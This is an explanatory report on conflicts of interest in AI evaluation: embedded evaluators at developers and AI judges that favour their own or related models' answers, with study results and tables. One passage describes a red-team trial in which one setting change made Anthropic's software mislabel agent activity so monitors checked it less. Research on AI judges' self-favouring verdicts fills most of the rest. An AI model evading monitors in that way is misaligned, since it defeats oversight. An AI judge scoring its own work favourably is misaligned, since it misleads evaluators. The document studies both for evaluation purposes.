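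Friendship can't easily explain this, because distant reviewers were also more favorable than very distant ones, and neither group was likely to know the authors. The journal also asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, which leaves less room for taste. The study's explanation is that scientists belong to schools of thought that disagree about what counts as good work. Closer reviewers may also understand the methods better, so their more favorable reviews could be partly deserved.

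Many AI evaluators share a school of thought with safety researchers at developers. Bak-Coleman traces much of the funding for evaluation groups to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. People in this circle tend to take the danger of catastrophe very seriously, which should make them harsher on some questions. They may also share a developer's view of which dangers deserve a test. Commissioning a second evaluator from the same circle would do little to reveal dangers that this shared view overlooks.

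### Working inside the developer

Embedded evaluators have more opportunities to become friends with a developer's staff. According to Reuters, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

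Such closeness can reveal things that nobody would find from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the company's software mislabel the agents' activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In casual conversation, employees may also mention worries that they haven't raised with management.

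During the Hugging Face investigation, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, and when the first set of records was too limited, they requested a fuller one. Being in the building makes it easier to notice that something is missing, though an outside team could have asked for the same things by email.

Reviewers of US medical research grants face a similar trade-off between knowledge and ties. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health were better informed about projects in their own area, but also more biased in favour of them. Their knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them. Grant reviewers don't share an office with applicants, though, so the balance could be worse for an embedded evaluator.

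Accountants call it a "familiarity threat" when a long or close relationship makes an auditor too sympathetic to a client or too ready to accept its work. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found signs of this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, which covers almost 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories. Inspectors reported fewer violations if they had inspected the same factory before. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference, because inspection firms may have sent the same inspectors back to factories that had few problems.

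Anthropic has compared its arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. That system has a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described a culture too deferential to the banks. One supervisor said he had seen examiners start to take the bank's side within three weeks. This evidence is anecdotal and can't show how much stricter examiners based elsewhere would have been.

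US nuclear plants also have resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The resident inspectors had missed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the commission had regarded the operator as a good performer and so had inspected less and asked fewer questions. A good reputation can have this effect on outside inspectors too, but resident inspectors hear the company's account of itself every day.

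Banks and nuclear plants can't refuse inspectors who have a legal right to enter, whereas embedded AI evaluators work at the developer's invitation. These evaluators therefore have the same problem of familiarity as the inspectors, and they also fear losing access.

### When evaluators publish unwelcome findings

METR has criticised companies that gave it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in the staff survey. In November, METR contradicted Anthropic's public statement that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the speedup roughly twofold would have told readers more than calling it less than twofold.

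METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of the criticism. Anthropic gave it extensive internal data after the May review, and employee-like access in October. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than three months after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in revealed how many agents took part. These cases show that developers don't always drop evaluators that criticise them. They are weaker evidence about smaller evaluators, because METR is the best-known organisation in the field and dropping it would have made headlines.

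The November finding may also have been less unwelcome to Anthropic than it looks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its risk policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On the larger question of catastrophic risk, METR agreed with Anthropic. A finding that the developer disputes and that harms its interests, for example by delaying a launch, would be a better test of independence.

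A critical report is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because a small bias can soften a report that remains critical. This is true even if publishing the report harms the evaluator's friendships or job prospects. An evaluator with no ties might rate a problem 8 out of 10 for seriousness, while one with ties rates it 7. Both reports would be critical, and the public would see only one of them. Suppose evaluators publish a critical report 60% of the time if their ties don't influence them and 40% of the time if they do. A reader who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should be 60% confident, after one critical report, that the evaluator is free of influence.

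Three critical reports would raise that confidence to 77% if each were independent of the others. METR's reviews of Anthropic aren't fully independent of one another, because the same organisation examined the same company within a few months. Readers also never see reports that went unwritten because a company quietly withdrew, or what evaluators would have reported if a developer had chosen to invite them.

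## Why AI judges favour their own answers

Many AI judges rank their own answers higher than other judges rank them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models answer doctors' questions and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers almost three places higher, on average, than the other seven models put them.

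An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. A model that solves more maths problems than its rivals should also choose its own solutions more often. Researchers disagree mostly about how much self-preference remains after controlling for answer quality.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge produces a verdict the way a chatbot produces any other text. Given the instructions, the question and the answers, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The verdict may be a letter, a number or a "yes", and sometimes follows written reasoning.

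In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers labelled A and B and replies with the letter of the better one. The order often affects the choice, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and combine the results. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), swapping the order of two news summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Because the judge has to pick a winner, even a slight preference for its own text can decide a close comparison.

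In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test how models respond to prompts that could put children at risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each score every response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (illegal, or openly helpful to an abuser). GPT-5.4 also wrote some of the responses, so it scores its own work. If it favoured its own responses, it might give some of them a 2 instead of a 3, and each of those scores could look reasonable by itself.

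Rubric grading replaces the overall score with a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer tells the patient to see a doctor. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some criteria describe faults, such as being too wordy, and a "yes" on these loses points. An AI judge can favour its own answers wherever a criterion is open to interpretation.

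Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared the three formats using the same answers and criteria. Self-preference was clearly strongest in pairwise comparison and about equally weak in the other two. To save money, they ran this test only on models with public weights, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial judges.

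### Recognising its own writing

An AI judge might recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in 2024, with models that are now old. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then received pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and answered separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

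The researchers then changed how well the models recognised their own summaries and measured how their preferences changed. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them a little further) on examples from 500 articles. The examples showed which summary was the model's own, but not which was better. Both models became more than 90% accurate at recognising their own summaries. As recognition improved, their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly, including on the collection of articles not used in the training.

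Any extra training might have had this effect, so the researchers also fine-tuned copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels. These copies fell on the same straight line, which suggests that preference follows recognition whatever the training was for. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their authors' names and sometimes swapped the names. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even if the other model had written it. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2.

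Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove models prefer their own answers because they recognise them. Fine-tuning can change many things in a model at once, and nobody had the tools to trace the cause inside the model.

More recent results are mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each of a set of programs, then measured how often the judges wrongly passed programs that had failed a test. When a judge correctly claimed a program as its own, it was 1.88 times as likely to make this mistake as it was with unrelated models' programs. When it failed to recognise its own program, it was 0.72 times as likely. Recognition might explain this difference, but a judge may also be more likely to claim a program it rates as correct.

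When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the authors' names on answers to 200 of their medical questions, the average advantage that judges gave their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The advantage should have grown if self-preference came from knowing who wrote an answer. However, the judges may already have recognised their own answers without the names, or developers may have trained them to avoid open favouritism. In either case, hiding the names did not remove the advantage.

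### Familiar wording

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply by scoring text higher when it finds the wording predictable. Researchers measure this with perplexity. If a judge gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text, the text has a perplexity of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. Less predictable wording has a higher perplexity. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

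In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Nearly all the judges gave higher ratings to the answer with lower perplexity, even in pairs that didn't include their own text. On this account, self-preference is a side effect of favouring familiar wording, and judges would also favour answers from another model that writes in a similar way.

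If familiarity alone explained self-preference, it should disappear when judges compare equally familiar texts. Pombal and colleagues tested this by dividing answers into quarters by perplexity. In the most familiar quarter, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own code as other models' code, but only 1.03 times as likely for medical answers. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison.

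*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. At −0.4, perplexity accounts for 16% of the variation in judges' choices. The study measured preference for one language over another rather than self-preference, but it suggests that familiarity is only one of several influences.

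Rewriting an answer makes it less familiar to the model that wrote it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same catchy style. Llama 3.1 8B awarded itself 18.7 percentage points more wins than a reference panel did before the rewriting, and 7.2 points more afterwards. But rewriting also makes an answer harder to recognise, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to familiarity and how much to recognition.

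### Making the same mistake twice

Suppose a model counts the days from 1 January to 1 March 2024, forgets the leap year and answers 59 instead of 60. If it later judges its own answer against a rival's 60, it may repeat the mistake and mark the rival wrong. It would have accepted 59 from any model, so this isn't favouritism, but its own answers benefit because they contain the mistakes it fails to detect.

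The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Models that solved more problems also judged other solutions more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. One would expect this if models struggle to judge solutions to problems they can't solve.

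Many models make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, so the only correct verdict was "no". Five judges from different developers still agreed more often than chance about which failures to pass. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.31 for following instructions and 0.15 for code. Since a rival's answers often contain the same errors as the judge's own, a judge that repeats those errors will sometimes raise the rival's score too.

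### Better answers or a biased judge

Comparing two judges' verdicts on the same answers can reveal bias without outside labels, though the share of wins one judge gives itself can't. If GPT-4 prefers its own answers to GPT-3.5's in 70% of comparisons, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 55% of the same comparisons, the shares add up to 125%, so at least one model chooses its own answers too often. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 100% for every pair of models they compared, but these totals can't show which judge is wrong.

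Gold labels can. Harmful self-preference means preferring one's own answer when the gold labels say it is worse. Its rate is

times the judge picks its own worse answer / times its own answer is worse.

An AI judge can legitimately prefer its own answer when that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues separated legitimate preference from bias by looking only at questions where one answer was right and the other wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model they tested, chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 97% of the time, but when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

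These two figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is the right one on 90 questions and the wrong one on 10. It picks its own answer on 88 of the 90 and on 8 of the 10. Of its 96 votes for itself, 92% are correct, yet its rate of harmful self-preference is 80%. A developer would trust this judge after seeing only the first figure but reject it after seeing only the second.

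Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues used the judgments of three other AI models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the gold standard. They measured a model's bias by subtracting the share of wins this panel gave it from the share it gave itself. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

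The panel is an imperfect reference. It agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 answer pairs, and it may share some preferences with the judges it is used to check.

Small models seemed far more biased than large ones by this measure, but a judge that picks winners at random can also score high on it. Qwen2.5-0.5B exceeded the panel's figure by 41.7 points, and Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1. A random judge will pick its own answers about half the time. If the panel picks those answers 8% of the time, the random judge exceeds the panel's figure by 42 points without favouring itself.

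### Favouritism or guesswork

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this kind of guesswork explains most of the self-preference that earlier studies reported. Self-preference looks harmful only when the judge's own answer was worse, which tends to happen on questions that are hard for the judge. On such questions, the judge will often pick the wrong answer, whichever model wrote it.

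They tested this with a control group. For each question where the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, they found another model whose answer had also lost. They then replaced the judge's answer with that model's answer and asked the judge to choose again. The judge's real preference for itself is the difference:

excess = chance of picking its own worse answer − chance of picking the other model's worse answer.

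Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 37,448 comparisons, reproducing four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and both Chen teams. Some of the results were:

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
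| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The smallest Qwen model's choices were close to random. GPT-4, the best-known example of self-preference, judged its own poor summaries more harshly than other models' poor summaries, although this result rests on only 59 summaries and on GPT-5's classification of which were poor. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

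In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6% is the average share of the self-preference effect that the control removes. The conference's plain-language summary instead describes it as the share of reported instances without real self-preference. Experiments that end with a negative excess push the average up, because a fall from 18.7% to −12.6%, for example, counts as a reduction of 167%. The 89.6% matches the average over the 50 experiments other than news summaries, 17 of which ended at or below zero. In the other 33, the average reduction was about 78%, so roughly a fifth of the effect remained. That fifth is probably a little too high, because selecting positive results favours those that came out high by chance.

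The replacement answer might also contain a different mistake, and a judge that repeats its own mistakes when judging would favour its own wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. Repeated mistakes may explain much of the raw effect, but they don't seem to explain the excess.

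A judge that guesses can still distort a ranking. If it awards half the wins to a model that deserves 8%, that model moves up the table whether or not the judge wrote its answers. Replacing a judge that favours its own answers with an equally weak one from another developer would remove that bias, but it would not reduce the distortion caused by guessing.

### Rubrics and medical answers

Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 and earlier. Pombal and colleagues used newer ones and asked whether clear criteria prevent self-preference. Their 12 judges graded answers to IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which tests whether they can write working programs. A computer can check answers to both, so the researchers knew every correct verdict. For HealthBench's medical criteria, they treated the majority vote of five AI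 judges as correct.

They then took the criteria that each answer had failed and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed them. The table shows this rate for the judge's own answers divided by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so 1 means no self-preference:

| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
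| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 for code is less alarming than it looks, because it comes from dividing by a small number. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, so it made few mistakes with other models' programs. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. On instructions, GPT-5's ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53, a range that includes 1, or no effect.

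Some AI judges are stricter with their own answers. When judging medical answers, Llama 4 Maverick was about 30% less likely to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from the same family, was 20% less likely. Nobody has shown what causes this.

On HealthBench's 100-point scale, GPT-5's self-preference amounted to between four and five points after accounting for its general leniency, and that of the small Gemma 3 4B to almost 11. Either amount could change the ranking of closely matched models. Judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and more on criteria that describe a fault. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a more accurate judge on instructions but raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

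Ansari and colleagues studied more recent judges on 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. For each answer, they compared the rank from its author with the average rank from the seven other judges. Everyone was ranking the same answer, so a model couldn't look biased merely by writing well. All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The three measures the researchers used sometimes disagreed, as these five judges show:

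| Judge | Places gained in own ranking | Extra score for own answer (0–5 scale) | Rivals ranked below own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen if a judge scores every answer harshly but its own less harshly. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually did too. The Qwen models rarely ranked themselves near the top, but still ranked themselves higher than any other judge did.

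The average gap of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far a typical judge moves its own answer, because the other judges are biased too. If each of eight judges moves its own answer up by x places, the other seven answers fall by an average of x/7 places in that judge's ranking. The measured gap is then x + x/7, which equals 1.22 when x is about 1.07.

Without the scoring criteria, the judges still favoured their own answers by an average of 1.26 places on 100 of the questions, although one judge, Qwen 3.8 27B, no longer showed a clear preference. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

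Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 everyday questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar to clean it. To exclude judges that were guessing, the researchers kept only those that could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. They then compared how often each judge chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that didn't include that answer, and also counted unusual harshness towards a judge's own answers as bias. More capable models were often no fairer than weaker ones, and some were less fair.

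Their method depends on two AI models to decide which answers are equally good. The models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, but the researchers treated two answers as equal only if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Some of the pairs classified as equal therefore probably differed in quality. In a set of deliberately difficult pairs, human experts agreed with about 80% of the classifications.

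### What survives the quality objection

Roytburg and colleagues found the excess mainly in the larger models. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B kept excesses of about 20 points, while the smallest Llama model had none. Large models make fewer mistakes, so these figures come from only 50 and 58 questions, but the pattern also appears across the other sizes of Qwen. This pattern matters because developers tend to use their most capable models as judges.

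Pombal and colleagues also checked whether strong models' failures are harder to spot. They grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5 still had a ratio of about 14 among the hardest programs and 7 among easier ones, though none among the easiest. This doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because a program that is easy for most judges may contain an error that GPT-5 in particular misses.

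On medical criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answer as Claude's. The criteria were the same for both answers, so a difference in their difficulty can't explain the gap. But when Pombal and colleagues compared judges only with models of similar quality, Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95 and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. Judges with ratios this close to 1 can appear biased or unbiased depending on the comparison.

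The medical rankings provide the strongest evidence that self-preference is real in current models, since every judge saw identical answers and all eight leaned toward their own. The rankings don't show that this preference is harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol may rate highly a kind of medical answer that the other judges underrate, and also tend to write that kind. Ansari and colleagues' physicians haven't finished their blind review of the answers. If they rank Sol's answers as highly as Sol does, then the other seven judges underrated them.

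## How AI judges favour related models

An evaluator can avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge its own answers, but the replacement judge may be closely related to that model and may favour it for that reason.

### How models come to be related

Two models are most obviously related when they have the same developer. Developers reuse training data, design choices and rating guidelines from one model to the next, so their models tend to learn similar standards for a good answer.

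Models from different developers can share a base model, because some companies publish their models' weights and let others train them further. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, built Molmo-7B-D from a Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In 2023, university researchers created Vicuna by training Meta's Llama on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna is therefore related to Llama through its weights and to OpenAI's models through its training text, but neither link is apparent from its name.

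Finally, two models can learn from the same text even if neither wrote it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues identified data from the later stages of a judge's training as one influence on self-preference, so shared data might also lead two models to favour similar answers. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

### Preference leakage

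A judge can inflate the score of a model from another developer if that model was trained on the output of a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. A generator model writes answers to thousands of questions, a developer trains a student model on them, and a judge then scores the student. If the judge is related to the generator, it may favour the style, format and wording that the student learned from the generator, and so give the student a higher score than an equally capable but unrelated judge would.

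Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a generator and a judge can be related. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through further training or by learning from its answers, or both can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both generators and judges. Each generator answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training often uses other models' answers. The judges then compared the smaller models' answers to 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, two standard tests.

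The leakage score measures how far two judges disagree about the same pair of students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above that student's average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the judges, which is 18.3 here.

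Averaged over both tests, the scores were:

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, their verdicts also suggested that Gemini was the most biased judge and Llama the least. The score doesn't separate the two judges in a pair, so one strongly biased judge could account for most of the results in the table. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may write alike and favour similar answers, which would hide any leakage between them.

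To compare the kinds of relatedness, the researchers used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Link between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For inheritance, the student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a new student, and the original model then judged that new student. The bias was almost as strong after this extra generation. In the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged students of their successors. These older judges were also weaker, and a judge that guesses more often gives every student closer to half the wins, which lowers the score. The drop to 2.8% may reflect poorer judging as well as a more distant relationship.

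When the researchers mixed text by people or various other models into the training data, the leakage score fell with the generator's share, but there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. The smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because they learn little from their training data except habits that recur constantly, such as format. Leakage was lowest for maths questions, which have definite answers, and higher for writing and programming.

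### Why leakage is hard to spot

In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 could usually recognise its own news summaries, but the judges in the leakage experiment couldn't recognise their students' answers. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time when they saw one answer at a time, about as often as by guessing.

However, the answers did contain traces of their origin. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier to identify which of three student models had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Much of the bias seems to come from style and format. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove either the original style or the format, then used a later Gemini model as the judge. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style and to 9.8% without the format. For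 the Llama and Gemini students, it fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% in both cases.

An evaluator can rule out self-preference by knowing which model is the judge and which is being rated, but ruling out leakage also requires knowing where the rated model's training data came from. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both used GPT-4 as the judge and ranked models, including Vicuna, that had been trained on text from GPT models.

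There is only weak evidence that this bias changed the published rankings. AlpacaEval ranked three sizes of Vicuna an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena's human voters did, and ranked GPT-4, its own judge, one place higher. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two leaderboards also use different questions.

### Family preference

A judge can also favour a related model without any training data passing between them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four model families with public weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. According to the paper, no judge rated its own answers.

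The obvious test is to compare how often a judge picks its own family with how often it picks the others. The Qwen judge looks very biased on this test, since it gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the wins in their comparisons and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%. The Yi judge looks fair, at 49.7% and 50.1%. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so the test mixes quality with bias. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

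| Family that wrote the answers | Wins from its own family's judge | Average wins from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Llama's difference reflects rounding. The Yi judge, which had looked fair, favoured its related model as much as the Qwen judge did. The average difference was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). A gain of that size would raise a 50% win rate to 56.7%, a lead of about 47 Elo points.

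Differences in answer quality don't seem to explain the result. Two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and the family effect was slightly larger after adjusting for their verdicts. Those verdicts are a rough measure of quality, though, because the two people agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs.

Familiar wording probably contributes to judges' preference for related models. The judges' perplexity was about 2 on text from their own family and 4 on text from other families, so they assigned roughly twice the probability to each token of a related model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because the same features may make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more highly rated.

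The 6.7-point estimate could be too low, because the judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which removes the judges' tendency to pick the first answer, but also any family preference. On the remaining pairs the effect was 21.1 points, but that isn't a fair estimate either, because a disproportionate share of those pairs came from the more consistent judges.

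The effect was also positive when the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller judges from the same families, at 4.6 and 6.6 points in two versions. But the paper doesn't specify which size of model wrote the answers. If the smaller models wrote them, these repeats measured self-preference.

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth found smaller effects, one of them negative, on a different task in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models judged feedback on short stories, much of it written by smaller models from the same three families. The Gemma judge gave its own family's model a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other two judges did, and the Llama judge gave its family's model one 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge gave its family's model one 2.8 points lower. Awuni's experiment used the same generations of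 all three families, and Qwen gained 7.6 points there. Stahl and colleagues had retrained some of the smaller models to give better feedback, which may have weakened their family style. Whatever the reason, evaluators can't assume that family preference measured on one task applies to another.

AI judges of image captions show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write a caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores. The researchers adjusted the scores for how high each judge's scores tended to be and for how well each model's captions scored overall.

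Four of the models were based on Qwen. When they judged one another, 9 of the 12 adjusted scores were above average, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four models. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors. One of these, LLaVA-NeXT, reused LLaVA-1.5's training data and its component for passing images to the language model, so shared training is a plausible cause.

Known links between models don't explain every such preference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from a Chinese rival, strongly favoured each other's captions. They may have been trained on some of the same text, but Koyama and colleagues couldn't tell because OpenAI keeps the details of GPT-4o's training secret. The adjusted scores show how unusual a judge's opinion was, not how many points it added, so readers can't compare them with Awuni's percentages.

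### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Naming the author can create a bias that the judge didn't show before. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with a task that involved no writing, so that judges couldn't respond to a familiar style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

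Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Some of those selections were better, since most other judges liked them too. After adjusting for quality and for each judge's severity, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This preference disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the bias vary between them also found no significant self-preference, which eases the concern that excluding judges produced a desired result.

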